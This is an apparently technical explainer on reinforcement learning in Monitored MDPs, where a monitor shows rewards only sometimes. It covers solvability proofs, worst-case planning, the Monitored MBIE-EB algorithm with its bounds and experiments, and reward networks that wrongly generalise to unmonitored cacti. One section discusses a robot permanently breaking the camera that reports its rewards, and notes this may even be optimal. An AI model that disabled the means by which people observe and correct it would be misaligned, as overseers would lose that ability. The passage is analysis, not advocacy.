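The theorem contains no bound on how long the agent needs. With noisy rewards on the three small grids, the reward-model agent needed up to twice as many steps as the oracle, which always sees the rewards. Parisi and colleagues measured a slightly larger slowdown with the three harder monitors:

| Test case | Oracle, noisy rewards | Reward model, noisy rewards | Ratio | Ratio without noise |
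|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Monitor | 23,087 steps | 56,346 steps | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Limited-Time | 26,977 steps | 58,790 steps | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Limited-Use | 20,197 steps | 47,342 steps | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Hidden rewards slow learning only a little when rewards are noiseless, because the agent needs to see each reward only once. Noisy rewards have to be seen repeatedly, so every ⊥ leaves the agent with one fewer sample to learn from. The step counts exclude the few runs that didn't settle on an optimal policy in time, so the ratios for noisy rewards probably understate the slowdown slightly.

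The experiments also used a constant learning rate of α = 1, which doesn't satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. This did no harm because the agent's moves in these grids always have the same effect. Where the monitor's next state is random, as in N-Monitor and Limited-Time, the agent can expect the same return whichever state comes next. If slippery floors or strong currents made the effects of moves random, α = 1 would keep the Q-values from ever settling.

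The step bound that Kazemipour and colleagues proved for their model-based learner depends on how often the monitor works. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it also grows with 1/ε³ and 1/(1 − γ)⁵, where ε is the smallest shortfall in return that counts as noticeable. Halving ε multiplies the bound by eight, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the learner was much faster in practice.

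### Mon-MDPs that the agent can't tell apart

To work out when learning is impossible, Parisi and colleagues compare Mon-MDPs by the evidence they can produce. They take all Mon-MDPs with the same joint states, joint actions, transitions and monitor rewards. A trajectory τ is a record of everything the agent can see over some number of steps, namely the states, the actions, the proxy rewards and the monitor rewards. Two Mon-MDPs m₁ and m₂ are *indistinguishable* if

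P(τ | m₁, π) = P(τ | m₂, π) for every policy π and every finite trajectory τ.

This relation divides the Mon-MDPs into separate classes, and an agent cannot learn which member of a class it is in, however much experience it gathers.

Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it lets the monitor function vary. Take an ordinary MDP in which the agent sees every reward. It is indistinguishable from one in which all the rewards have the opposite sign and the monitor flips them back. What is best in one is worst in the other, so even an ordinary MDP would be impossible to learn. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this by comparing only Mon-MDPs that share the same truthful monitor function and differ in nothing but their environment rewards. With that restriction, the classification works as intended:

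- A Mon-MDP is *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for every member of its class.
- It is *unsolvable* if no such policy exists.
- An unsolvable Mon-MDP is *hopeless* if its class contains every possible environment reward function.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of failure with two small grids. In the first, every cell always returns ⊥, so the agent learns nothing about the environment rewards and the Mon-MDP is hopeless. In the second, only the top-middle cell always returns ⊥, while one of the other cells shows +1 and the rest show 0. An optimal policy walks over the top-middle cell if its hidden reward is +1 and goes around it if the reward is −1. No policy is optimal in both cases, so this grid is also unsolvable. It isn't hopeless, though, because walking over visible zeros to the +1 is better than collecting only zeros, whatever the hidden reward is. For such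 cases, Parisi and colleagues suggest planning for the worst member of the class, which leads to the minimax-optimal policy.

"Hopeless" refers only to the environment rewards. If a camera is dead and each request to it still gives a monitor reward of −0.2, the agent can learn to stop asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead call a Mon-MDP hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function in the class. The dead-camera example doesn't meet this definition, because a policy that keeps making useless requests is never optimal.

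### No algorithm works for a whole unsolvable class

The proof is short:

1. The probability of a trajectory is the probability that the algorithm chooses the recorded actions, multiplied by the probability that the Mon-MDP responds as recorded. The algorithm chooses its actions from the record alone, so its part is the same for every member of the class. The Mon-MDP's part is the same because the members are indistinguishable.
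2. The algorithm is therefore equally likely to end up with any given policy in every member.
3. Suppose it were certain to end up with an optimal policy in every member. A finite Mon-MDP has only finitely many possible sets of optimal policies, since each set depends only on which actions are best in which states. The final policy would therefore, with probability 1, belong to all of these sets at once.
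4. At least one policy would then be optimal for the whole class, which contradicts the assumption that the class is unsolvable.

Parisi and colleagues point out that an algorithm that never learns and always follows the same policy is still "correct" wherever that policy happens to be optimal.

Their own argument relies on a lemma that fails when there are ties. According to the lemma, every unsolvable Mon-MDP has an indistinguishable counterpart with which it shares no optimal policy. Suppose a robot must choose between a room with a visible reward of 0 and a room whose hidden reward is also 0. Every policy is optimal here, so this Mon-MDP shares an optimal policy with every Mon-MDP indistinguishable from it. It is still unsolvable, because no single policy is optimal both when the hidden reward is +1 and when it is −1. The proof above avoids the problem by considering the whole class of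 indistinguishable Mon-MDPs at once.

### A hidden reward may not matter

Kazemipour and colleagues define solvability more strictly. They call a Mon-MDP unsolvable if there is any environment reward the agent can never observe, and solvable only if its class has a single member. They reason that a larger class contains Mon-MDPs with "possibly different optimal policies", though those policies may also be the same.

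Suppose every episode begins with a step on which only one action is available, and the agent never sees the reward x for that step. Since x adds the same amount to every policy's return, the best policy doesn't depend on it. This Mon-MDP is solvable under the original definition but not the stricter one. Q-learning with a reward model still finds the optimal policy, because a wrong reward estimate for the first step doesn't affect any choice.

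A hidden reward doesn't always prevent the agent from learning the optimal policy, even if the agent could avoid that reward. Suppose a robot chooses once between two doors, each of which locks behind it. The left door leads to a hidden reward x and then, one step later, to a visible reward of 1. The right door leads to a visible reward of 1 on the fourth step and nothing before that. At γ = 0.99, the left door is worth x + 0.99 and the right door 0.97, so the left is better if x is above about −0.02. If x could be anything from −1 to 1, the Mon-MDP is unsolvable. But if the robot knows that no reward in this environment is negative, the left door is best for every possible x and the Mon-MDP is solvable. A designer can therefore sometimes make a Mon-MDP solvable by narrowing the range of possible rewards, without adding sensors.

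| Rewards the agent can never observe | Original definition | Kazemipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solvable | Solvable |
| Only that of an unavoidable first step | Solvable | Unsolvable |
| That of a cell it could cross or avoid, which may be good or bad | Unsolvable | Unsolvable |
| All | Unsolvable and hopeless | Unsolvable |

The stricter definition is easier to check because it only requires looking for rewards that the agent can never see, while the original requires comparing optimal policies across a whole class. Mohammedalamen and Bowling returned to the original meaning in 2026, so the meaning of "unsolvable" varies across papers on Mon-MDPs.

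### Breaking the monitor for good

Suppose a robot can knock its only camera off a shelf, and nobody ever replaces it. The monitor then has a state BROKEN, which it never leaves and where it always returns ⊥. From there the robot can't return to any joint state with a working camera, so the Mon-MDP isn't ergodic and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

The classification doesn't account for this danger, because two Mon-MDPs count as distinguishable if any policy could reveal a difference between them, including policies that never go near the shelf. The Mon-MDP is therefore solvable if a careful robot could see every reward, even though a clumsy robot would never learn them.

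An example shows that solvability isn't enough. A robot starts in a hall with two doors. Opening one of them permanently breaks the camera that lets the robot see its rewards, and the robot doesn't know which door that is. Behind either door, it repeatedly chooses between the same two chores. One chore earns 1 each time and the other earns 0, but the robot doesn't know which is which. This gives four possible versions of the task, all solvable because a robot that opens the safe door can see the rewards for both chores. But whichever door an algorithm picks, the camera breaks in half of the versions, and the robot then has to guess. Averaged over the four versions, it ends up with the wrong chore at least a quarter of the time, so in at least one version it fails with probability 25% or more. Parisi and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe solvable Mon-MDPs as those in which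 the agent can learn an optimal policy. The necessary evidence exists, but the agent may lose its only chance to collect it.

More exploration makes the problem worse. The convergence proof requires an agent that tries every action repeatedly, and one of those actions breaks the camera. If random exploration picks that action with a probability of 0.1% per step, the camera has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that an agent designed to become optimal in the long run in any environment has to try everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. Those events include the permanent loss of a monitor.

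Directed Exploration-Exploitation, which explores by heading for the joint state-action pair it has tried least often, would do especially badly. Once the camera is broken, the pairs that need a working camera can no longer be reached, so their counts stop growing and one of them soon becomes the permanent goal. The ratio β = log t / N(goal) then keeps rising, so the agent keeps exploring and never uses what it has learned. Parisi and colleagues list the need to reach every pair among the method's limitations.

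How well the robot can learn the rewards depends heavily on when the camera breaks. If it breaks before the robot has seen the rewards, the robot can rely only on its initial guesses. If it breaks later, the averages in the reward model stop changing. Suppose two actions differ by 0.01 in mean reward, and each report has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 25 reports on each action, the robot ranks them in the wrong order with a probability of about 24%. After 400 reports on each, the probability is about 0.2%. The robot still might not find the optimal policy, but the expected loss is tiny. Breaking the camera may even be part of an optimal policy if monitoring lowers the return of a robot that already knows all the rewards.

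Researchers have proposed remedies for irreversible mistakes in ordinary MDPs, and these also apply to monitors. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. Its method restricts the agent to policies that are guaranteed to be safe, meaning that they preserve ergodicity, and encourages it to explore within that limit. A robot exploring this way would stay away from the shelf until it knew how to pass without touching the camera. But the agent may miss the best policy if that policy is outside the safe set.

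*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead gives the agent an extra action that calls a human to bring it back from an irreversible state. An action that gets the camera repaired would make BROKEN a temporary state and the Mon-MDP ergodic again. The call could have a negative monitor reward without affecting the guarantee, because an agent with GLIE exploration keeps trying every action regardless of its reward. The Mon-MDP would also be ergodic without a call if the owner had a 1% chance each day of noticing the broken camera and fixing it, although the robot would wait an average of 100 days for its next report.

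## What should an agent do about rewards it can never observe?

Suppose a household robot can observe its rewards in every room except the cellar, which has no camera. If the best policy depends on the cellar's rewards, more experience won't reveal it, but the robot still has to decide whether to go down. Parisi and colleagues proposed that it plan for the worst rewards consistent with what it can observe. Kazemipour and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm and proved a limit on the number of steps it needs.

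### One worst case for every policy

The agent can't tell the true Mon-MDP from others that differ only in the hidden rewards. The minimax objective is to find the policy whose lowest possible value, across all of these, is as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over M′ of V^π(s; M′) ]

Here M′ runs over these indistinguishable Mon-MDPs, and V^π(s; M′) is the expected return in M′ from joint state s under policy π.

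Problems of this form can be hard, because each policy may have a different worst case. In a Mon-MDP, all policies share the same one. Write d^π(s^e, a^e) for the expected number of times that an agent following π takes action a^e in state s^e, with later times discounted. The environment part of the policy's value is then

Σ d^π(s^e, a^e) × R̄^e(s^e, a^e), summed over all environment states and actions.

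The numbers d^π are never negative, and they depend only on the policy and the transitions, which are the same in every M′. Lowering a hidden reward therefore never raises a policy's value. Setting every hidden reward to its lowest possible value, r_min, minimizes the value of every policy at once.

The agent can therefore set each hidden reward to r_min and look for the best policy in the single Mon-MDP that results, which Kazemipour and colleagues call M↓. Kazemipour's 2025 master's thesis gives the Bellman equation for M↓, which is the usual equation with r_min in place of the hidden rewards, so ordinary planning methods can solve it. As in any MDP of this kind, at least one minimax-optimal policy is deterministic. If no reward is hidden, M↓ is the true Mon-MDP, so a minimax-optimal policy is optimal.

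This shortcut works only if all the hidden rewards can take their lowest values at the same time. Suppose the agent knows that one of two hidden cells has a reward of −10 and the other +1. Without discounting, a route through both always earns −9. If the agent assumed −10 for each, it would value the route at −20 and choose a visible penalty of −15 instead. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each hidden reward take any value in its range, whatever the others are.

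### What caution costs

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that chooses among three moves. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never observes which. Once it has tried LEFT often enough to conclude that it will never observe the reward, it assumes that LEFT leads to a snake and goes UP from then on.

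The example has no numbers, but the same paper's experiments give a snake a reward of −10, gold bars 0.1 and a treasure chest 1:

| Move | Reward if LEFT hides a snake | Reward if LEFT hides the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | −10 | 1 |
| UP | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RIGHT | −10 | −10 |

Going UP leaves the agent 10.1 better off than going LEFT if LEFT hides a snake, and 0.9 worse off if LEFT hides the treasure. In the second case, the agent loses 0.9 every time it faces the choice, because it never finds out what LEFT hides. An agent that instead maximised its expected reward would go LEFT only if it gave the treasure a probability above about 0.92.

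The thesis describes the same choice for a plant-watering robot that must not water a cactus. The robot waters an unfamiliar plant a few times. If it receives no number, not even a zero, it treats the plant as a cactus and stops. If the plant was not a cactus, the robot's behaviour is suboptimal but not catastrophic. Kazemipour considers this reasonable provided that watering a cactus is the worst possible outcome.

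This caution applies only to actions whose reward the agent can't observe in any monitor state. For all other actions, the agent relies on the rewards it has seen. A minimax-optimal robot therefore stays out of the cellar unless it has a strong reason to go in. A robot that treats ⊥ as a reward of zero would go into the cellar to do the things it would be penalised for elsewhere.

### How Monitored MBIE-EB learns

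The agent first has to find out which rewards the monitor never shows, and it can never be quite sure, because a reward it hasn't seen yet may just be one that the monitor rarely shows. If it becomes pessimistic about unseen rewards too soon, it may give up on a valuable one, but if it stays optimistic, it may keep returning to a cell whose reward it will never see.

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm deals with this by keeping two sets of Q-values, one for finding rewards and one for acting on them. The algorithm, monitored model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (Monitored MBIE-EB), extends MBIE-EB, which Strehl and Littman published in 2008 for ordinary MDPs. MBIE-EB is model-based, meaning the agent estimates rewards and transitions from experience and plans with those estimates. To make the agent try unfamiliar actions, MBIE-EB adds a bonus of β/√N to each estimated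 reward, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state and β is a constant.

**Separate bonuses.** A Mon-MDP has three unknowns, and the agent learns about them at different rates. Monitored MBIE-EB therefore gives each its own count and its own bonus:

| Unknown | What the agent counts | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | Times it took a^e in s^e and saw the reward | β^e / √N(s^e, a^e) |
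| Monitor reward | Times it took a^m in s^m | β^m / √N(s^m, a^m) |
| Transitions | Times it took joint action a in joint state s | β / √N(s, a) |

Suppose a robot makes the same move from the same cell 100 times and asks for monitoring 20 of those times, and the monitor always reveals the reward when asked. The count for the environment reward is 20. The joint counts are 20 for moving and asking and 80 for moving without asking. The count for the monitor reward of a request also includes requests in every other cell, so it may be in the hundreds. The robot can then estimate the penalty for asking much more precisely than the reward for the move.

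If the agent has never seen the environment reward for some state and action, the algorithm pessimistically replaces both the missing average and its bonus with r_min, but keeps the other two bonuses. The count for a hidden reward stays at zero, so without this replacement the algorithm would remain optimistic about it.

Pessimism causes a problem when the monitor is unreliable. If the monitor doesn't show the treasure's reward on the agent's first visit, the agent assumes it is −10 and has no reason to come back. So in some episodes, the agent ignores the environment and monitor rewards and pursues an observation reward instead, which is 1 if it sees an environment reward that it has never seen before and 0 otherwise.

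The thesis gives an example with one cell, four moves and a choice of whether to ask. The agent has asked only once, while moving right. Asking while moving left, up or down would now earn an observation reward of 1, and the other five joint actions would earn 0.

The agent doesn't know in advance which joint actions will produce a report, and its past average is no help. As long as it hasn't seen a particular reward, every attempt to see it has failed, so the average is zero. Once it has seen the reward, there is nothing left to earn. The algorithm therefore uses the highest chance of success that the failures so far leave plausible. It calculates this with KL-UCB, an upper confidence bound that is especially tight for yes-or-no outcomes. After n failures and no successes, the bound is

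1 − exp(−b/n)

where the constant b sets how confident the agent wants to be. With b = 3, a chance of 26% is still plausible after 10 failures, but only 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. If the true chance were 3%, a run of 100 failures would have a probability of only about 5%. (Kazemipour and colleagues computed the bound numerically because KL-UCB has no closed form in general, but with no successes the formula above is exact.)

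The agent adds another bonus, β^obs/√N(s, a), for uncertainty about the transitions, and then uses these values to plan whole routes. If it can see a reward only after pressing a button, the planned route includes pressing the button.

**Alternating between the two.** At the start of each episode the agent decides whether to *observe* or to *optimize*, and it keeps to one policy until the episode ends:

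1. It compares the number of observe episodes so far with a quota, κ*(k), that depends on the episode number k.
2. If it is within the quota, it plans with the observation values. If not, it plans with the estimated rewards, their bonuses and r_min for unseen rewards.
3. It takes the action with the highest planned value on each step, and updates its counts and averages with what it sees.

The mathematical proof uses a large constant as the quota, so all the observe episodes come first. The experiments used the logarithm of k to base 1.005, which keeps growing, but more and more slowly. This quota exceeds k until about episode 1,460, so the agent does almost nothing but observe until then. By episode 10,000, observe episodes make up about 18% of the total.

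The agent isn't cautious during observe episodes. Suppose a hidden cell has a true reward of −10, and the monitor shows observable rewards only 5% of the time. The agent has to try the cell about 60 times before the chance of having missed an observable reward falls below 5%, and those tries add up to a true reward of −600. "Minimax-optimal" describes the policy the agent eventually learns, not its behaviour while learning. An agent that might do serious damage with a single mistake would need some other protection during training.

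### How many steps it needs

Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for Mon-MDPs. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value in M↓ on all but

Õ( |S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ) )

steps. The symbol Õ means that the expression leaves out constant factors and logarithms. The other symbols are:

- **|S| and |A|:** the numbers of joint states and joint actions.
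- **H:** the maximum length of an episode.
- **ε:** the largest shortfall in expected return that still counts as good enough.
- **γ:** the discount factor.
- **ρ:** the smallest probability, other than zero, with which the monitor shows an environment reward. Because zero doesn't count, rewards that stay hidden don't make the bound infinite.
- **δ:** the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. It appears only inside the logarithms.

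The thesis gives a slightly different form, with (1 − γ)⁶ and no H, because it sets the episode length roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

If the monitor works only 5% of the time, ρ = 0.05 and 1/ρ = 20. An agent that needs 100 reports to estimate a reward must make about 2,000 visits, so the formula suggests that learning takes up to 20 times as long as with a perfect monitor.

The proof in the appendix is more favourable than this. The agent also has to learn where each joint action leads, and the number of visits this takes grows with |S|. Whichever takes longer, learning the transitions or learning the rewards, determines the bound. If 1/ρ is below roughly |S|, the transitions take longer, and the bound becomes |S|² |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵), without any ρ. In effect, one factor in the bound is the larger of |S| and 1/ρ:

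| Grid with a button | Joint states | Factor at ρ = 1 | Factor at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| 10×10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The crossover is approximate because the bound leaves out constants. But in all except very small tasks, the guarantee is hardly worse for a monitor that works 5% of the time than for a perfect one. By the time the agent has made enough visits to learn the transitions, it has also seen enough rewards, even with a poor monitor.

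When 1/ρ does dominate, no algorithm can do much better. Kazemipour and colleagues show this for a bandit problem with k actions. An earlier theorem by Mannor and Tsitsiklis states that finding an action within ε of the best takes a number of tries that grows at least as fast as k/ε². If the monitor shows each result only with probability ρ, then on average only a fraction ρ of the tries are informative, so the agent needs 1/ρ times as many. (The written proof adds two conditional averages without weighting them by their probabilities. The result still holds, because whether the monitor works doesn't depend on which action the agent chose.)

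The lower bound settles only the dependence on ρ, and the rest of the upper bound is probably far too large. In the slides for his thesis defence, Kazemipour calls the bound of the underlying algorithm loose and compares it with a known lower bound of |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for ordinary MDPs. At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the two differ by a factor of at least ten million. For the 3×3 Button grid with 50-step episodes and ρ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps, even without the constants that the formula omits.

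The experiments needed only tens of thousands of steps, but they used settings that the theorem doesn't cover. At γ = 0.99 and any ε up to 1, the theorem requires β to be above 1,000. Kazemipour and colleagues used 0.0005, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The theorem is therefore evidence that the approach is sound, but it doesn't guarantee the speed of the tuned version used in the experiments.

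### The experiments

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with Directed Exploration-Exploitation, which Parisi and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Optimism*. They ran each method with 30 random seeds at γ = 0.99. Every 100 steps, they paused training and measured the current best policy's average discounted return over 100 test episodes.

Every reward was visible in the River Swim test, so it tested only exploration. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than the older method. But training lasted only 100 episodes of 200 steps each, and with the published quota all of them except perhaps the first were observe episodes. The result therefore shows that the agent gathered useful data, but not that it switched to using that data at the right time.

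Kazemipour and colleagues designed the Bottleneck grid to include rewards that the agent can never see. The episode ends when the agent chooses STAY at the gold bars, for a reward of 0.1, or at the treasure chest, for a reward of 1. Stepping onto the snake gives a reward of −10. Several other cells give the same reward, but the monitor never shows it. The grid has a button monitor with the usual monitor reward of −0.2 per step. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the treasure that avoids the snake and the hidden cells, and switches the monitor OFF if it started ON.

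In one version the monitor always showed the observable rewards while ON, and in the other it showed them only 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy in both, though much more slowly in the second. Directed Exploration-Exploitation failed in both and kept going to the hidden cells.

It failed because its reward model started with random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and nothing corrected the values for the hidden cells. At γ = 0.99, staying forever in a cell with an estimated reward of 0.01 per step appeared to be worth 1, as much as the treasure. Staying in any hidden cell with a higher initial estimate therefore seemed to be worth more than the treasure.

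The fault is easy to repair. Kazemipour and colleagues remark in a footnote that the older method converges to the minimax-optimal policy in the long run if its reward model starts at the lowest possible value. The method still explores, because it ignores its reward estimates when it explores. The estimates for observable rewards then rise to their true values, and the others stay at the minimum.

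The fairer comparison is therefore in the appendix, where both methods start pessimistic. Kazemipour and colleagues tested them on Bottleneck with six kinds of monitor, which showed the observable rewards 100%, 80%, 20% or 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB still did better overall. Its advantage was larger with monitors with many states and actions, because the older method spends time on every combination, even those that don't matter.

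**Leaving out parts of the algorithm.** Kazemipour and colleagues also tested two simpler versions on Bottleneck, to check that the algorithm needs both pessimism and observe episodes:

| Version | All rewards observable | Some hidden, the rest always shown | Some hidden, the rest shown 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Optimistic about unseen rewards | Succeeds | Keeps visiting hidden cells | Not reported |
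| Pessimistic, without observe episodes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

With a reliable monitor, one visit is enough to learn whether a reward is observable, so pessimism alone works. An agent that relies on pessimism alone when the monitor is unreliable gives up on rewards it could have seen with more tries.

**A known monitor.** In another test, the agent knew from the start how the monitor worked, including its rewards, its transitions and which environment rewards it could show, so it had to learn only about the environment. On Bottleneck with the 5% button monitor, it found the minimax-optimal policy in about 30% fewer steps on average than when it also had to learn the monitor. Its learning speed was also similar with one expert to ask or four, and with a monitor that worked often or rarely. Telling a robot which rooms the cameras cover can therefore reduce how much it has to explore.

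On the 48 benchmarks from *Beyond Optimism*, Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than the older method in 43 and about equally well in the other five. Every reward in these benchmarks is observable, so they don't test pessimism, but they do show that being able to handle hidden rewards doesn't slow the agent down when there are none. The plots cover 20,000 training steps for every monitor, whereas Parisi and colleagues had allowed extra steps for the harder ones, so the results are better evidence of faster learning than of a better final policy. As in the earlier study, the test returns leave out whatever the agent lost while exploring.

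None of these experiments measures how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. In Bottleneck, the hidden cells have the lowest possible reward, so the worst-case assumption is correct and the minimax-optimal policy is also optimal. If the hidden cells had been harmless, the same algorithm would still have taken the detour around them, but the optimal score would have been higher.

### When worst-case caution is reasonable

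Caution works well in Bottleneck because the agent could lose far more than it could gain by entering a hidden cell, and it has a safe way around. Researchers have used pessimism for similar reasons in other parts of reinforcement learning, for example when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data that doesn't cover every action.

Caution is harder to justify when the possible harm is mild, and other attitudes to risk then lead to different choices. The table compares the snake example with a milder version in which the hidden reward for LEFT is either −0.5 or 1. UP earns 0.1 in both. *Regret* is how much more the agent could have earned if it had known the hidden reward.

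| Rule for choosing | LEFT hides −10 or 1 | LEFT hides −0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward (minimax) | UP | UP |
| Highest expected reward, if both are equally likely | UP | LEFT |
| Smallest worst-case regret | UP | LEFT |
| Smallest worst-case regret, if the agent may randomise | LEFT 8% of the time | LEFT 60% of the time |
| Best possible reward | LEFT | LEFT |

In the milder version, going LEFT could lead to a regret of 0.6, while going UP could lead to a regret of 0.9. The minimax rule still chooses UP because it doesn't account for how much the agent might gain. It would choose UP even if the hidden reward for going LEFT could be either −0.5 or 1,000.

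The rule also depends heavily on r_min, which the designer has to supply. Suppose a robot can get home either by crossing two hidden cells or by taking a route with a visible penalty of −15. With r_min = −10 and γ = 0.99, the robot values the hidden cells at −19.9 in total, so it accepts the certain penalty of −15 even though the cells may be harmless. With r_min = −5, it values them at −9.95 and crosses them. Setting r_min too low can make a cautious agent do real damage to avoid damage that may not exist, while setting it too high can lead the agent into hidden dangers that are worse than it assumes.

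If the only path to a goal worth 1 goes through a hidden cell, an agent with r_min = −10 never takes it. In such cases, making the reward visible may be better than changing the agent's attitude to risk. A temporary camera would be enough, since the agent can keep using its estimate of the reward after the camera is removed.

The thesis acknowledges that the minimax approach may be unnecessarily pessimistic and suggests a randomised algorithm as a possible remedy. Such an algorithm would make planning harder, because the worst case for regret depends on the policy. The worst case is the snake if the agent goes LEFT and the treasure if it goes UP, so the agent could no longer plan for a single Mon-MDP.

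Randomising would also achieve little in the snake example. An agent that goes LEFT 8% of the time reduces its worst-case average regret from 0.90 to about 0.83, but if LEFT hides a snake, the agent meets it 8% of the time. The agent sees the same thing whether LEFT hides a snake or the treasure, so it must go LEFT equally often in both cases, and no algorithm can get its average regret below about 0.83 in both.

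## Can a learned reward model stand in for an absent monitor?

A learned reward model can estimate rewards that no monitor ever shows by using similarities to monitored situations. For example, if a household robot has earned the same reward for sweeping in every monitored room, it will probably earn that reward for sweeping an unmonitored cellar too. Worst-case planning doesn't use this evidence and treats the cellar's rewards as completely unknown.

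### From a table to a network

In a reward table, an observed reward changes only one entry. The entry for a hidden reward keeps its initial value, and the agent can tell from the entry's count of zero that this value isn't based on any observed reward.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state instead of storing a separate entry for each, so each observed reward also shifts its predictions for other states. It outputs a number even for a state unlike anything in its training data, with no sign that the number is a guess.

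The reward-model agent in the plant-watering experiments has two networks, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained at the same time:

- **The reward network** takes the environment state and action and predicts the environment reward. It learns only from observed rewards.
- **The Q-network** takes the environment state and the monitor state and estimates a Q-value for every joint action. It learns from all steps, using the reward network's prediction R̂ in place of the reward. Its training target is R̂(s^e, a^e) + r^m + γ max Q̂(s′, a′).

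The reward network doesn't take the monitor state as input, so switching a camera off can't change the predicted reward. The Q-network needs the monitor state because future monitor rewards may depend on it.

The format of the input also makes it easier for the network to apply what it learned in one place to another. The plant-watering robot observes an 11×11 window centred on itself, so a dry plant underneath it always appears in the middle of the input, wherever the robot is in the room.

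### A room with half its rewards hidden

In the half-room test of the plant-watering task, only the left half of the room is monitored, but both halves have the same number of plants. In 10 training runs, the reward-model agent learned to water properly on both sides and earned about as much on the right as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which make some views on the right look different from those on the left.

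The agent that ignored steps with missing rewards also watered some plants on the right, but avoided those near the walls. A Q-network can therefore generalise to the unmonitored side without a reward model, though less reliably.

To measure how well the predictions carry over, Mohammedalamen and Bowling define an *overgeneralization ratio*:

E[ (R̂ − r^e)² | r̂^e = ⊥ ] / E[ (R̂ − r^e)² | r̂^e = r^e ]

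The ratio is the reward network's mean squared error where the reward is hidden divided by its error where the reward is visible. A ratio near 1 means the network predicts hidden rewards about as accurately as visible ones. In the half-room, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013.

A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the network is accurate, since a network that predicted 0 everywhere would be about equally wrong on both sides. In the half-room, however, both errors fell close to zero. Computing the ratio also requires the true hidden rewards, which a researcher has in simulation but a real robot's owner does not.

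### Why the half-room is still unsolvable

The robot succeeds in the half-room, which is formally an unsolvable Mon-MDP. This may seem to contradict the proof that no algorithm works for a whole unsolvable class.

In a second room that looks identical, the plants on the right could be silk, and watering them would earn −1. The robot would get the same data in both rooms, so it would learn the same behaviour and ruin the silk plants. The method succeeds in the first room, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested, but fails in the second. This is consistent with the proof.

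The network works in the half-room because of an added assumption that things with similar descriptions have similar rewards. If the designer knew that the reward for watering depended only on what was underneath the robot, the room with silk plants would be ruled out and the half-room would be solvable. Even a small table would then be enough, since it would need only four entries for watering (bare floor and the three dryness levels of a plant), and the robot could observe all four rewards on the left.

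The network learns a similar grouping without being given one, but the data can't confirm that the grouping holds on the right. A designer could hold back some of the visible rewards and test the network's predictions against them, but that would test them only on the left. One temporary sensor beside a plant on the right would be more informative, because its first reading would show whether the plant was silk.

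### The cacti

The plant-cactus room shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Each half of the room has four ordinary plants, and the unmonitored half also has four cacti. Watering a cactus earns a reward of −1, which the robot never observes. The robot learned not to spill water on the floor and watered the ordinary plants on both sides, but it also watered the cacti at a similar rate.

The robot could tell cacti from plants, because its input describes what is in each cell with three numbers: [0, 0, 0] for floor, [1, 1, 0] for an ordinary plant and [0, 1, 1] for a cactus. But it had no data on how this difference affects the reward. To see why, suppose the reward model is just a weighted sum of the three numbers, and consider only dry plants:

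predicted reward for watering = −0.2 + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

The −0.2 is the penalty for watering the floor. Since watering a dry plant earns +1, w₁ + w₂ must equal 1.2. The monitored data don't determine how to divide the 1.2 between w₁ and w₂, and they don't constrain w₃. Training often favours small weights, and the smallest that fit are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. These predict +0.4 for watering a cactus, so the robot waters it. The weights 1.2, 0 and 0 fit the data equally well but predict −0.2, so with them the robot would leave the cactus alone.

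The overgeneralization ratio in this room was 2.05 × 10⁹, which indicates a severe failure but is not a useful measure of its size. The reported uncertainty, ±6.83 × 10¹³, is more than 30,000 times the ratio. The problem is that the denominator, the error on visible rewards, approaches zero as the network learns those rewards. If the mean squared error on hidden rewards is 0.2, the ratio is 20 when the error on visible rewards is 0.01 and 2 billion when it is 10⁻¹⁰, even though the robot would water the cacti in both cases.

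### Planning for the worst few reward models

An agent that assumed the lowest possible value for every hidden reward would leave the cacti alone. But it would also stop watering ordinary plants on the right, losing everything the network gained in the half-room. A more selective approach is to train many reward networks from different random starting weights and be cautious only where their predictions differ. The predictions should match for familiar plants, because the data determine those rewards, but may differ for unfamiliar ones.

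In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling give a rule called *k-of-N* for planning with such disagreement. It scores a policy by drawing N possible models at random, computing the policy's return under each, and averaging the k lowest returns. The best policy has the highest expected score.

For example, suppose that ten reward networks predict these rewards for watering an unfamiliar plant:

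−0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9

For a familiar plant, their predictions all lie between 0.98 and 1.02. Standing still earns 0.

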